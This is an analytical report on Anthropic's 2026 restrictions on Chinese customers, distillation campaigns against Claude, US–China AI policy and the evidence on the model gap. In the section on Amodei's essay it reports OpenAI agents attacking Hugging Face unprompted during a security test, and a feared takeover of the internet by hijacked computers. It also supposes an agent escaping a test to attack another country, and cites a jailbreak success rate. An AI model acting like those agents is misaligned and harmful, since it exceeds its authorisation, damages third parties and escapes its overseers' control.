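Alibaba had another reason for caution because its own internet addresses were on the marker's list. An employee who connected through one could have drawn Anthropic's attention to the company. That would have been a risk to employees who were evading Anthropic's ban, and many companies would not consider protecting them a legitimate interest. From Alibaba's perspective, however, a competitor had put code on its programmers' computers to identify them.

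Every time an Alibaba programmer used Claude Code, parts of the company's source code went to an American competitor. This exposure was larger than the one created by the marker and unrelated to it, but Alibaba accepted it while it was reimbursing the cost. ByteDance's November rule addressed the problem more directly by restricting what any outside tool could read, regardless of who made it or how openly it behaved.

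### Reasons to leave and reasons to stay

Several Chinese commentators thought the account closures mattered as much as the code, because they showed that a foreign supplier could withdraw a tool programmers depended on. Dai Kun, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Yicai that more companies would reassess their dependence on foreign models, and that large businesses would adopt Chinese coding tools faster as a result. Guo thought big Chinese companies might no longer use foreign coding tools without restraint.

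Zhang Guobin, who runs a Chinese electronics website, went further in an interview with the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *從禁運芯片到封禁賬號* (2026). He saw the closures as part of a "technological cold war" in which the United States had moved from restricting chips to restricting people. He predicted that demand would move to places nobody could supervise and that open-weight models would gain a strategic opportunity. The trade in resold accounts supports the first prediction. Sputnik had its own reasons to publish such a view, but Chinese business papers published similar opinions.

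His account of the rules was less reliable. He complained that Anthropic had shut out paying customers who used "compliant" channels, such as companies registered abroad, and he likened the policy to exclusion by bloodline. Under the ownership rule, a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese group was not a compliant customer, and the rules were not based on nationality. Anthropic did apply them badly in some cases, so his complaint describes some users' experience more fairly than it describes the policy.

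The programmers who stayed with Claude have explained themselves less in public, so the evidence about them comes mainly from what they did. In November, ByteDance mentioned accounts that staff had paid for themselves, which suggests that some were still using them. Around the same time, other people in China were paying for accounts registered in Indonesians' names. Guo's assessment of the Chinese tools suggests why. He judged them equal to foreign ones at completing code, fixing bugs and handling routine projects, but thought they might still fall short on some harder tasks. Programmers who worked on those tasks could therefore have kept paying for Claude even if they distrusted Anthropic.

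### How Anthropic came to stand for American restriction

Anthropic became the main target of Chinese anger, although OpenAI had also made distillation accusations and had cut off developers in China in 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's ownership rule. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory to exclude companies because of who owned them, and it had publicly accused four Chinese developers by name. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued openly for denying China advanced technology. With the marker, programmers could then see for themselves a list of Chinese companies and a check for Shanghai time in a program that many of them used every day.

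Anthropic's reputation for caution made matters worse. 钟 thought that Anthropic used "safety" to mean that nobody stole the model or spread its abilities, while users meant that nobody collected their data or watched what they did. Zhang Guobin contrasted the hidden code with Anthropic's published promises of transparency, and said that people should worry less about whether a model lies than about whether the company running it deceives them. This criticism is hard to answer because it does not depend on any view of China or the regional rules.

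The anger soon reached people who build AI models. In September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that spread widely in China. Zhang (2026) translated parts of it in the ChinaTalk article *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on a chip, and he expected AI to match his work within a year. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for a tiny minority. "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI" to share it, he wrote, and he compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first.

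Liu worked for DeepSeek, one of the laboratories Anthropic had accused, and was defending its practice of publishing its models. DeepSeek did not endorse the post, but as of 18 September it had not asked him to remove it. Several prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. Comments on the forum Zhihu and the social network RedNote were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Commenters on a viral post are not a fair sample of Chinese programmers, and Liu broke off one passage for fear of the censors. Still, the reaction shows that a view this harsh was respectable among people who follow AI closely.

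Irene Zhang found the change striking because Chinese technologists had until recently thought that their American counterparts shared their hopeful view of technology and their practical interest in business. At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, she had tried to explain Amodei's position to a Chinese attendee. Amodei favours export controls on China because he believes that AI could multiply a country's power and that democracies should therefore stay ahead in it. The man, who had worked around AI for years, could hardly believe that this was the whole explanation.

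In her view, political analysts in Beijing tend to look for money or a coordinated plan behind such positions, and so miss that the Americans are sincere and that they quarrel with one another. Anthropic's conflict with the US government is a good example of such a quarrel. In the month before Alibaba's ban, the government had forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest products, and the two were still disputing military uses of Claude. That conflict probably made little difference to a programmer in Hangzhou whose account had just closed.

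## August to December 2026: policy in Washington and the reply from Beijing

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down and asked the US government to hold China back, mainly by keeping advanced chips from it. China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the essay, but later that month President Trump hosted Xi Jinping, and the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

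### How far American companies could slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

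He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
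3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought that spending an extra year or two on making models safer could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not think American companies could simply take that time. As Bauschard (2026) summarised the argument in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China.

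If American companies are six months ahead and spend six extra months on safety while Chinese laboratories carry on as before, the Chinese laboratories will catch up. To spend a full extra year on safety without falling behind, the Americans need a lead of at least a year or an agreement that slows China too. This explains why Amodei combined a plea for caution at home with measures against China.

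He agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He wrote that Chinese projects would run "alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The claim about alignment is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei had just described American agents attacking a company without being told to, and he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic. American laboratories may still be more careful than Chinese ones, but "carefully preventing" overstates their success.

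To keep the American lead, Amodei asked the government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted it to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He expected these measures, if they worked, to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, when he thought AI would matter most to the balance of power.

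Amodei nevertheless accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. According to a report by the French broadcaster RFI, reposted by the Chinese-language site Aboluowang, he compared such talks to the Cold War negotiations on limiting strategic weapons. The comparison suits his position in that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while remaining adversaries, but their arsenals were roughly comparable, whereas Amodei wanted to negotiate from a growing advantage.

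### The policy paper of 14 May

Four months earlier, Anthropic had made a fuller case for restricting China in *2028* (2026), which described two possible futures. In one, American models were 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese laboratories were nearly level, and the Chinese Communist Party used AI for repression at home and cyberattacks abroad.

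Anthropic argued that repression has always been limited by the need for people to carry it out, and that AI could remove that limit. It pointed to the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang and to the Chinese army's purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles. These examples support the fear of military use better than Anthropic's ownership announcement of September 2025, which gave no examples. But they concern Chinese models and do not show that anyone used Claude in this way.

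The paper also argued that a large lead would be safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic added that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. That result comes from only one technique, and R1-0528 was about a year old when the paper appeared.

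Anthropic made three requests:

- The government should tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and stop smuggling and remote access through foreign data centres.
- It should punish distillation, help American companies detect it, and consider a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal.
- It should promote exports of American AI.

In the paper, Anthropic called distillation "illicit" and "systematic industrial espionage". But its request that Congress pass a new law suggests it was not certain that existing law already covered distillation.

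Anthropic also complained that Chinese laboratories used American models as tools for their own research, which is a different concern from distillation. A programmer at a Chinese laboratory might use Claude to fix the software that trains the laboratory's next model, without using any of Claude's answers as training data. The laboratory would still benefit, and the traffic would look like any other programming work. This gives Anthropic a reason to exclude such laboratories altogether instead of looking only for signs of copying.

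The two documents agree about chips but differ in emphasis. In May Anthropic wanted a "commanding" lead and faster adoption of AI by democracies, while in September Amodei wanted American companies to use part of their lead to slow down. These aims conflict to some extent, because slowing down shortens the lead unless China slows as well.

### Whether the controls had produced a lead

Anthropic called American chip controls "incredibly successful", citing an analysis forecasting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures suggest that Huawei was far from replacing the chips China could not buy. The falling percentage could reflect growth in Nvidia's production rather than a drop in Huawei's.

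Chinese models were much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at two to three months, down from 12–14 months, and noted that the lead had shrunk while the United States was tightening its controls.

Anthropic attributed the narrow gap with Chinese rivals to Chinese talent, smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic again urged tighter controls in July, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation. The argument may be right, but it is difficult to test because a wide gap would be taken as evidence that the controls worked, and a narrow one as evidence that China was evading them.

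Jeffrey Ding had this sort of reasoning in mind when he accused Anthropic of an "unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence" in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. That is somewhat harsh, because Anthropic did answer one important objection in its paper. Some people think shortages force Chinese laboratories to invent more efficient methods, and Anthropic replied that finding such methods also takes a lot of computing power. It also cited Chinese executives who called the shortage of chips a chief constraint. Their complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt, but they don't establish how many months the controls added to the American lead.

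Amodei's plan depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead was two or three months in 2026, American companies would need either a long period of tighter controls or Chinese consent to take the extra year he wanted.

*Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made the opposite complaint to most critics, that slowing down would help China. Amodei had tried to prevent this by limiting the slowdown to the size of the lead. He could also have argued that if Chinese laboratories depended on copying American models as heavily as Anthropic believed, they would slow down too, since they would have fewer advances to copy.

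### Commercial interest, open models and cooperation

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. People's Daily Online republished the report as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, added that an AI company seems more valuable once people regard it as "strategic infrastructure".

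Americans raised similar doubts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He did not want the industry to police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

Amodei had expected accusations of hype and of trying to capture regulators. His plan included legislation as well as action by companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how far AI could take over building its successors, and govern the pace of development more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

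The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind all backed the September proposal within a day, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. They would all benefit from restrictions on Chinese rivals, which weakens their support as evidence of good faith. Jensen Huang, who had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared, also had a commercial interest, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that Amodei wanted to keep from China.

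In its October prospectus, however, Anthropic attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue to customers who broke its rules. This suggests that enforcement had a real financial cost, and a company about to sell shares has good reason to be careful with such figures.

The argument over open models had begun before the essay. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, and then published its parameters. Supporters of open models accused Anthropic of pushing the Trump administration towards closed models. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) reported Amodei's answer that he opposed selling chips to China but did not oppose open models.

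His answer is only partly convincing. A ban on chip sales applies to a Chinese laboratory whether or not it publishes its models. But the May paper treated publication as a danger in itself, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Chinese laboratories also produce many of the open models that developers use most. According to the Asia Society, four of the six most used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models from many companies, were Chinese. Any policy that weakened those laboratories would leave developers with fewer strong open models, even if nobody intended that.

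Other critics thought the essay would make agreement with China harder. *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, argued that Amodei could not call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cited a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledged that the study did not cover political leaders.

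Amodei's terms are a more serious obstacle than his vocabulary. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would never accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of restrictions to obtain limits on both countries. Under that approach, the United States would bargain with chip controls. Amodei wanted to keep them in place during any talks, and wrote in November of "holding the line on export controls".

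Bauschard raised the possibility that a large American lead could itself provoke a conflict. If Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage, they might act before that happened, for example against Taiwan. He also asked what a "lead in AI" meant, since one country could have the best model while the other had more factories and robots. Anthropic partly answered this in its May paper by treating adoption and worldwide sales as separate areas of competition, though it ranked model intelligence first.

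Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose criticism of Anthropic spread widely in China that month, wrote that other companies' models would advance even if he stopped working on his own. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded in Zhang's translation. Neither side can safely stop alone, and each can cite the other's work as a reason to continue.

### Beijing's answer and the September summit

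During the summer China's Ministry of Commerce had denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. Anthropic's May paper, however, cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation of American models a "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depended. A former ByteDance researcher had also described distillation as a shortcut that saved laboratories from building their own data supplies. Neither statement proves any particular case of distillation, but both make a blanket denial hard to believe.

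The ministry's answer to Amodei's essay focused more on American power than on distillation. It called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, who noted that the ministry was treating a personal blog post as White House policy. The mistake was understandable, because Amodei had endorsed the Treasury secretary's view of China and was asking the government for measures it had already partly adopted.

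Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow the country down. That would be true if Amodei expected China to cooperate out of goodwill, but he was relying more on pressure. His approach was consistent, though it gave Beijing little reason to trust the offer.

The governments dealt with each other separately from this exchange. Shultz (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Sam Altman of OpenAI was reportedly due to attend a state dinner during Xi's visit, and mocked Amodei for telling CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up the hotline and encourage further cooperation.

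A hotline could help if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. It does not require either country to slow down or allow inspections, so it falls well short of the global coordination in Amodei's third step. Still, it suggests that the hostile language of early September had not prevented practical agreements.

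### Bills, threats and a new rule on data centres

American officials pursued chips and copying through several channels, and had got further with chips by December.

| Measure | What it targets | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access bill | Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad | House passed it 369–22 in January 2026; Senate had not passed it by mid-May |
| Distillation bill | Copying of American models | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in April |
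| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All foreign nationals' use of two models | Commerce withdrew it on 30 June |
| Treasury sanctions | Chinese laboratories accused of copying | Threatened in July |
| Commerce rule on remote computing | Large-scale use of advanced chips by companies with Chinese parents | Adopted in November |

The January bill addressed a gap that Anthropic described in May. US law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Alibaba and ByteDance could reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. In November the Commerce Department addressed the same gap with its licence rule for data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered groups.

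This rule also comes closest to requiring companies to identify their customers, because a data centre cannot follow it without finding out who owns the companies that rent its chips. Anthropic also has to find out who owns its customers to enforce its ownership rule, but it has no comparable legal duty because the regulation does not cover the sale of answers from a model. The regulation also does not help Anthropic find a reseller's customers, who need only an ordinary account and a modest amount of Claude's computing power.

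In the same month, Commerce extended the suspension of one restriction, its Affiliates Rule, as part of the trade truce, so its China policy depended on trade negotiations as well as security.

The US government issued more statements about distillation than binding measures against it. The White House and the State Department had condemned it in April, and Bessent threatened sanctions in July after the release of Kimi K3. The Pentagon listed Alibaba in June, but that was a separate matter, and it remained legal to sell AI services to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary.

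### The White House accord and the Pentagon case

In the United States, Anthropic was cooperating with one part of the government while fighting another in court. The company had made four promises of closer cooperation when the June export order ended. On 29 September a wider group of companies joined President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the title did not limit the accord to future systems.

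Amodei wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. Nvidia was among the participants despite Huang's opposition to a slowdown. The participants may have found it easier to agree on inspection than on slowing down, since a company can hire an auditor and keep developing models as fast as before.

The court case concerned the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused any restrictions. On 25 September, four days before the accord, a federal appeals court upheld the label by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk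 Designation Upheld* (2026).

In August a federal court in California had ruled differently on a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, which still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon's argument resembles the one Anthropic uses against Chinese-owned customers. Anthropic excludes them because of what a government could force them to do, and the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic because of what Anthropic could do to a model the military relied on. But Anthropic had openly tried to limit how the military used Claude, whereas most companies covered by the ownership rule had done nothing to attract suspicion. The dispute also makes it harder to see Anthropic as an instrument of American policy, as some of its Chinese critics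 do.

### Early December

On 3 December the White House set deadlines for carrying out the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule will end on 10 January 2027 unless Commerce extends it again.

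The December commitments concern how companies control their own models, not which customers they accept. Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese groups' foreign subsidiaries was therefore still based on its own policy and contracts.

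## What the restrictions had achieved by December 2026

Anthropic wanted to keep Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude and to stop Chinese laboratories from copying it. By December 2026 it had made Claude harder and riskier to get in China, but published data do not show how far use had fallen. Much of the traffic on a large international marketplace had moved to Chinese models, mostly before Anthropic's July crackdown. The best Chinese model had fallen well behind on one prominent index, just after the index changed its tests.

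### Use of Claude in China

Even Anthropic has difficulty counting Claude's users in China, because resellers and VPNs hide where requests come from. The company publishes the number of accounts it bans, but this doesn't show how many people stopped using Claude, since a banned user can buy another account.

The effect of the restrictions is also hard to judge from Anthropic's accounts. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to almost $17 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so growth elsewhere more than made up for any revenue lost through the summer closures.

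The 5% to 7% in that headline is the share of revenue from customers who broke Anthropic's rules over nine months, and the share could have fallen or risen sharply during that time. It would be about 6% for the whole period if these customers provided 8% of revenue in the first half of the year and 4% in the third quarter, or 4% in the first half and 8% in the third quarter.

Reports from the resale market suggest that Chinese demand for Claude continued despite the restrictions. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relayed a report in early October that the resale trade had expanded rapidly. An occupant of an office building in Beijing's university district said six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

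The resale market can grow even as fewer people use Claude. Suppose Anthropic closes 1,000 accounts, and 700 of their owners turn to resellers while the rest give up. The resellers gain 700 customers, but Claude loses 300 users.

Prices would be a better guide, because resellers would have to charge more if bans made accounts scarce. But the prices reported in May were for relayed requests, which Qian found resellers selling for as little as a tenth of Anthropic's price, while those advertised in the autumn were for whole accounts that had passed an identity check. Even if prices held steady, access to Claude could have declined if resellers were secretly supplying a cheaper model.

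袁 wrote in October that many users in mainland China had kept their accounts for years. Some of them thought ordinary chat led to fewer bans than complicated technical work. If they are right, the bans affect programmers most, who also have the most reason to pay a reseller.

Use probably fell most inside large companies. Alibaba had been reimbursing its programmers for Claude until it banned Claude Code in July, and the September closures affected business customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. A company cannot easily replace accounts for thousands of employees the way an individual can replace one for a few hundred yuan.

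### Distillation after the accusations

Anthropic's accusations do not seem to have deterred the laboratories. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included five distillation campaigns totalling nearly 200 million exchanges, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot and said it had used Claude to analyse images from surveillance cameras. Analysing such images is closer to the state uses Anthropic had warned about than copying coding skills is, although shops and offices have such cameras too.

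Anthropic attributed 151 million of the exchanges to Alibaba. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that they ran from May to July and peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The June letter to two senators had described an Alibaba campaign that averaged 640,000 exchanges a day and ended on 5 June.

If both counts cover the same operation, and the lower rate held from the start of May until 5 June, about 128 million exchanges took place in the next eight weeks. The daily rate would then have more than tripled, to about 2.3 million. Anthropic may also have found traffic that it had missed in June, so some of the increase may reflect better detection.

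At the peak, each account made up to about 860 exchanges a day, compared with an average of 26 in the campaign that Anthropic described in June. Bans may have made new accounts scarce, leading the operators to use the surviving ones more heavily. Or the operators may have moved to accounts with higher limits, such as those of companies that use the API.

The Alibaba figures end in July, so they cannot show whether the summer closures worked. 袁 reported that in October Anthropic described a new two-stage classifier for detecting distillation requests and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation. Anthropic put the classifier's false alarm rate below 0.1%. An outsider would also need to know how much distillation the classifier missed to judge whether distillation had declined, and 袁 mentions no estimate of that.

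### Customers who moved to Chinese models

The most widely quoted evidence of a shift to Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens each model on its service processes. In the year to April 2026, Chinese laboratories' share of the tokens from its nine largest suppliers rose from 15% to 52%, according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). Total traffic grew 11-fold, so the other suppliers' traffic still grew about sixfold.

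In the last week of February, Chinese models overtook American ones in global token usage for the first time, according to *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster CGTN. The most used model that week was M2.5 from MiniMax, a company Anthropic had just accused of distilling Claude. In the first two weeks of June, Chinese models in the top 20 processed twice as many tokens as American ones, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Sureka's *Washington export curbs on Anthropic models lift competitive pressure from Chinese AI*.

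American companies also shifted toward Chinese models. In July, about 60% of the tokens they used on OpenRouter went through Chinese models, by Bloomberg's estimate. GuruFocus, a financial data company, put the share at 63% in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cannot explain most of this, because Chinese models were already well ahead when Commerce issued it on the evening of 12 June. Anthropic's July closures explain even less, because they came later and affected customers with links to China, while most American companies could still buy Claude.

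Price is a more likely cause. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost 87 cents per million output tokens, about a sixtieth of Fable 5's price. Customers can also run many Chinese models on their own servers, where no government can order the developer to switch them off. Sureka noted that the June order made that advantage more valuable.

The order may therefore have added to the shift, but its effect is hard to isolate. The newsletter China AI Dispatch (2026) reported that Moonshot and Zhipu released new coding models in the same week, so a jump in the use of Chinese models after 12 June could have come from either the order or the new models.

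Token counts also exaggerate how far customers had turned away from Claude. Anthropic's models processed about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but took roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026). On those figures, customers paid about seven times as much per token for Claude as for other models. They were probably sending routine work to cheap models and keeping Claude for harder tasks. But OpenRouter's counts also miss some of the shift, because they exclude companies that run Chinese models on their own machines.

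OpenRouter's figures are of little use for studying programmers inside China. China AI Dispatch argued that these programmers had learned from the June order that access to an American model was "a revocable license", and that those who had not already begun switching were now starting. As evidence it cited a forum thread in which someone asked whether anyone had replaced Claude Code or Codex with Kimi K2.7 Code. The question shows interest in switching, but not that the person asking had switched.

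Alibaba's count of Qoder users dates from May and covers the whole world, so it does not measure the effect of the July ban. The ban must have moved some Alibaba programmers to domestic tools at work. It is less clear what they used at home, or how many programmers elsewhere in China also switched.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Until the autumn, most published estimates suggested that Chinese models were catching up with American ones. In April, Stanford University's AI Index found them almost level, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026). In June, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record low gap, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported an even smaller gap in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

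In December, by contrast, a new ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis had no Chinese model in its top ten, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12th with 47.

| Estimate | Date | Chinese shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May 2026 | 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
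| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | 28% (47 points against 65) |

These percentages come from different scales, so they do not form a single trend. If Artificial Analysis added 100 points to every score, the models' order and the point gaps between them would stay the same, but the shortfall would drop from 28% to 11%.

A lag in months is easier to interpret. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14.

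Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, including non-Chinese ones, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. Eight points is only about 5% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so a small percentage gap can still represent months of work. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so the four-month lag suggests that the leaders were improving faster than usual in 2026.

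The strongest evidence of Chinese progress was Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, in the middle of the crackdown. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. Moonshot must have done most of the training before the July closures, so K3's results can't be used to judge what those closures achieved.

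The December ranking alone also cannot show that the restrictions created the gap. Artificial Analysis changed its index at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more private tests. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. 祁, who runs an AI business, thought the new tests better reflected what matters in a model and may have exposed weaknesses that older benchmarks missed. If so, much of the gap probably existed before July, and the restrictions did not create that part.

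In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and software, and the crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be longer than Epoch's average but well within the range since 2023, so it would not prove that anything unusual had happened.

### How much a laboratory gains from distillation

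American officials have made the strongest claims about the value of distillation. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and said that it made development significantly faster and cheaper. But neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantified distillation's role in China's wider AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted.

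Experiments on smaller models show that distillation can be very effective. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47% on a demanding American school mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

A model may need far fewer examples than that. Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a similar Qwen model on just 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the same competition rose from 27% to 50%, and the training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips. A laboratory could therefore gain a lot from a small, well-chosen set of answers. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek made up only 1% of the February total, but they may have been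 disproportionately useful.

These results cannot be converted directly into months of Chinese progress. Both experiments used fairly small models and concentrated on reasoning, and the Qwen models had already learned a great deal from their original training. DeepSeek also had full access to its teacher's reasoning, whereas Anthropic tries to prevent outsiders from extracting Claude's. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the better method for a small model, but that surpassing the best existing models might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

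Distillation and computing power also partly complement each other. 祁 argued that the most valuable training data now shows how a strong model completes a long job, including how it reads the code, finds the fault, runs tests and changes its plan when something fails. A laboratory can collect such records from Claude with few chips of its own, but it still needs a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning. 祁 accepted that nobody could yet say how much distillation had contributed to any particular Chinese model.

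### A preserved lead or faster self-reliance

Supporters of the restrictions expect Chinese laboratories to fall behind without American models to learn from. As 祁 described it, each improvement in Claude used to give Chinese laboratories a better model to learn from, so American progress partly helped them catch up. American companies are now trying to prevent this while using their own models to develop the next ones. If both efforts succeed, American models will improve faster and Chinese laboratories will learn less from them.

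China AI Dispatch argued the opposite, comparing the restrictions to American export controls on chips. Those controls put pressure on Chinese computing but also sped up the development of Chinese chips, and Chinese laboratories kept training competitive models. Cutting off Claude, it argued, should similarly send customers and money to Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek. The comparison is imperfect, because a programmer can change models in an afternoon, while building a chip industry takes years. Easy switching helps domestic models win customers, but it doesn't help them solve the problems on which they still trail Claude.

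The two arguments lead to different predictions:

| What to observe | If restrictions preserve the lead | If restrictions speed up self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in months on an unchanged test | Grows after access closes | Grows briefly at most, then shrinks |
| Chinese laboratories' own rate of improvement | Slows, most of all at those that distilled heavily | Holds steady or rises |
| Tools used by programmers in China | Many still pay resellers for Claude | Domestic tools gain users and revenue |
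| Chips used for training in China | Shortage persists | Chinese chips replace Nvidia's |

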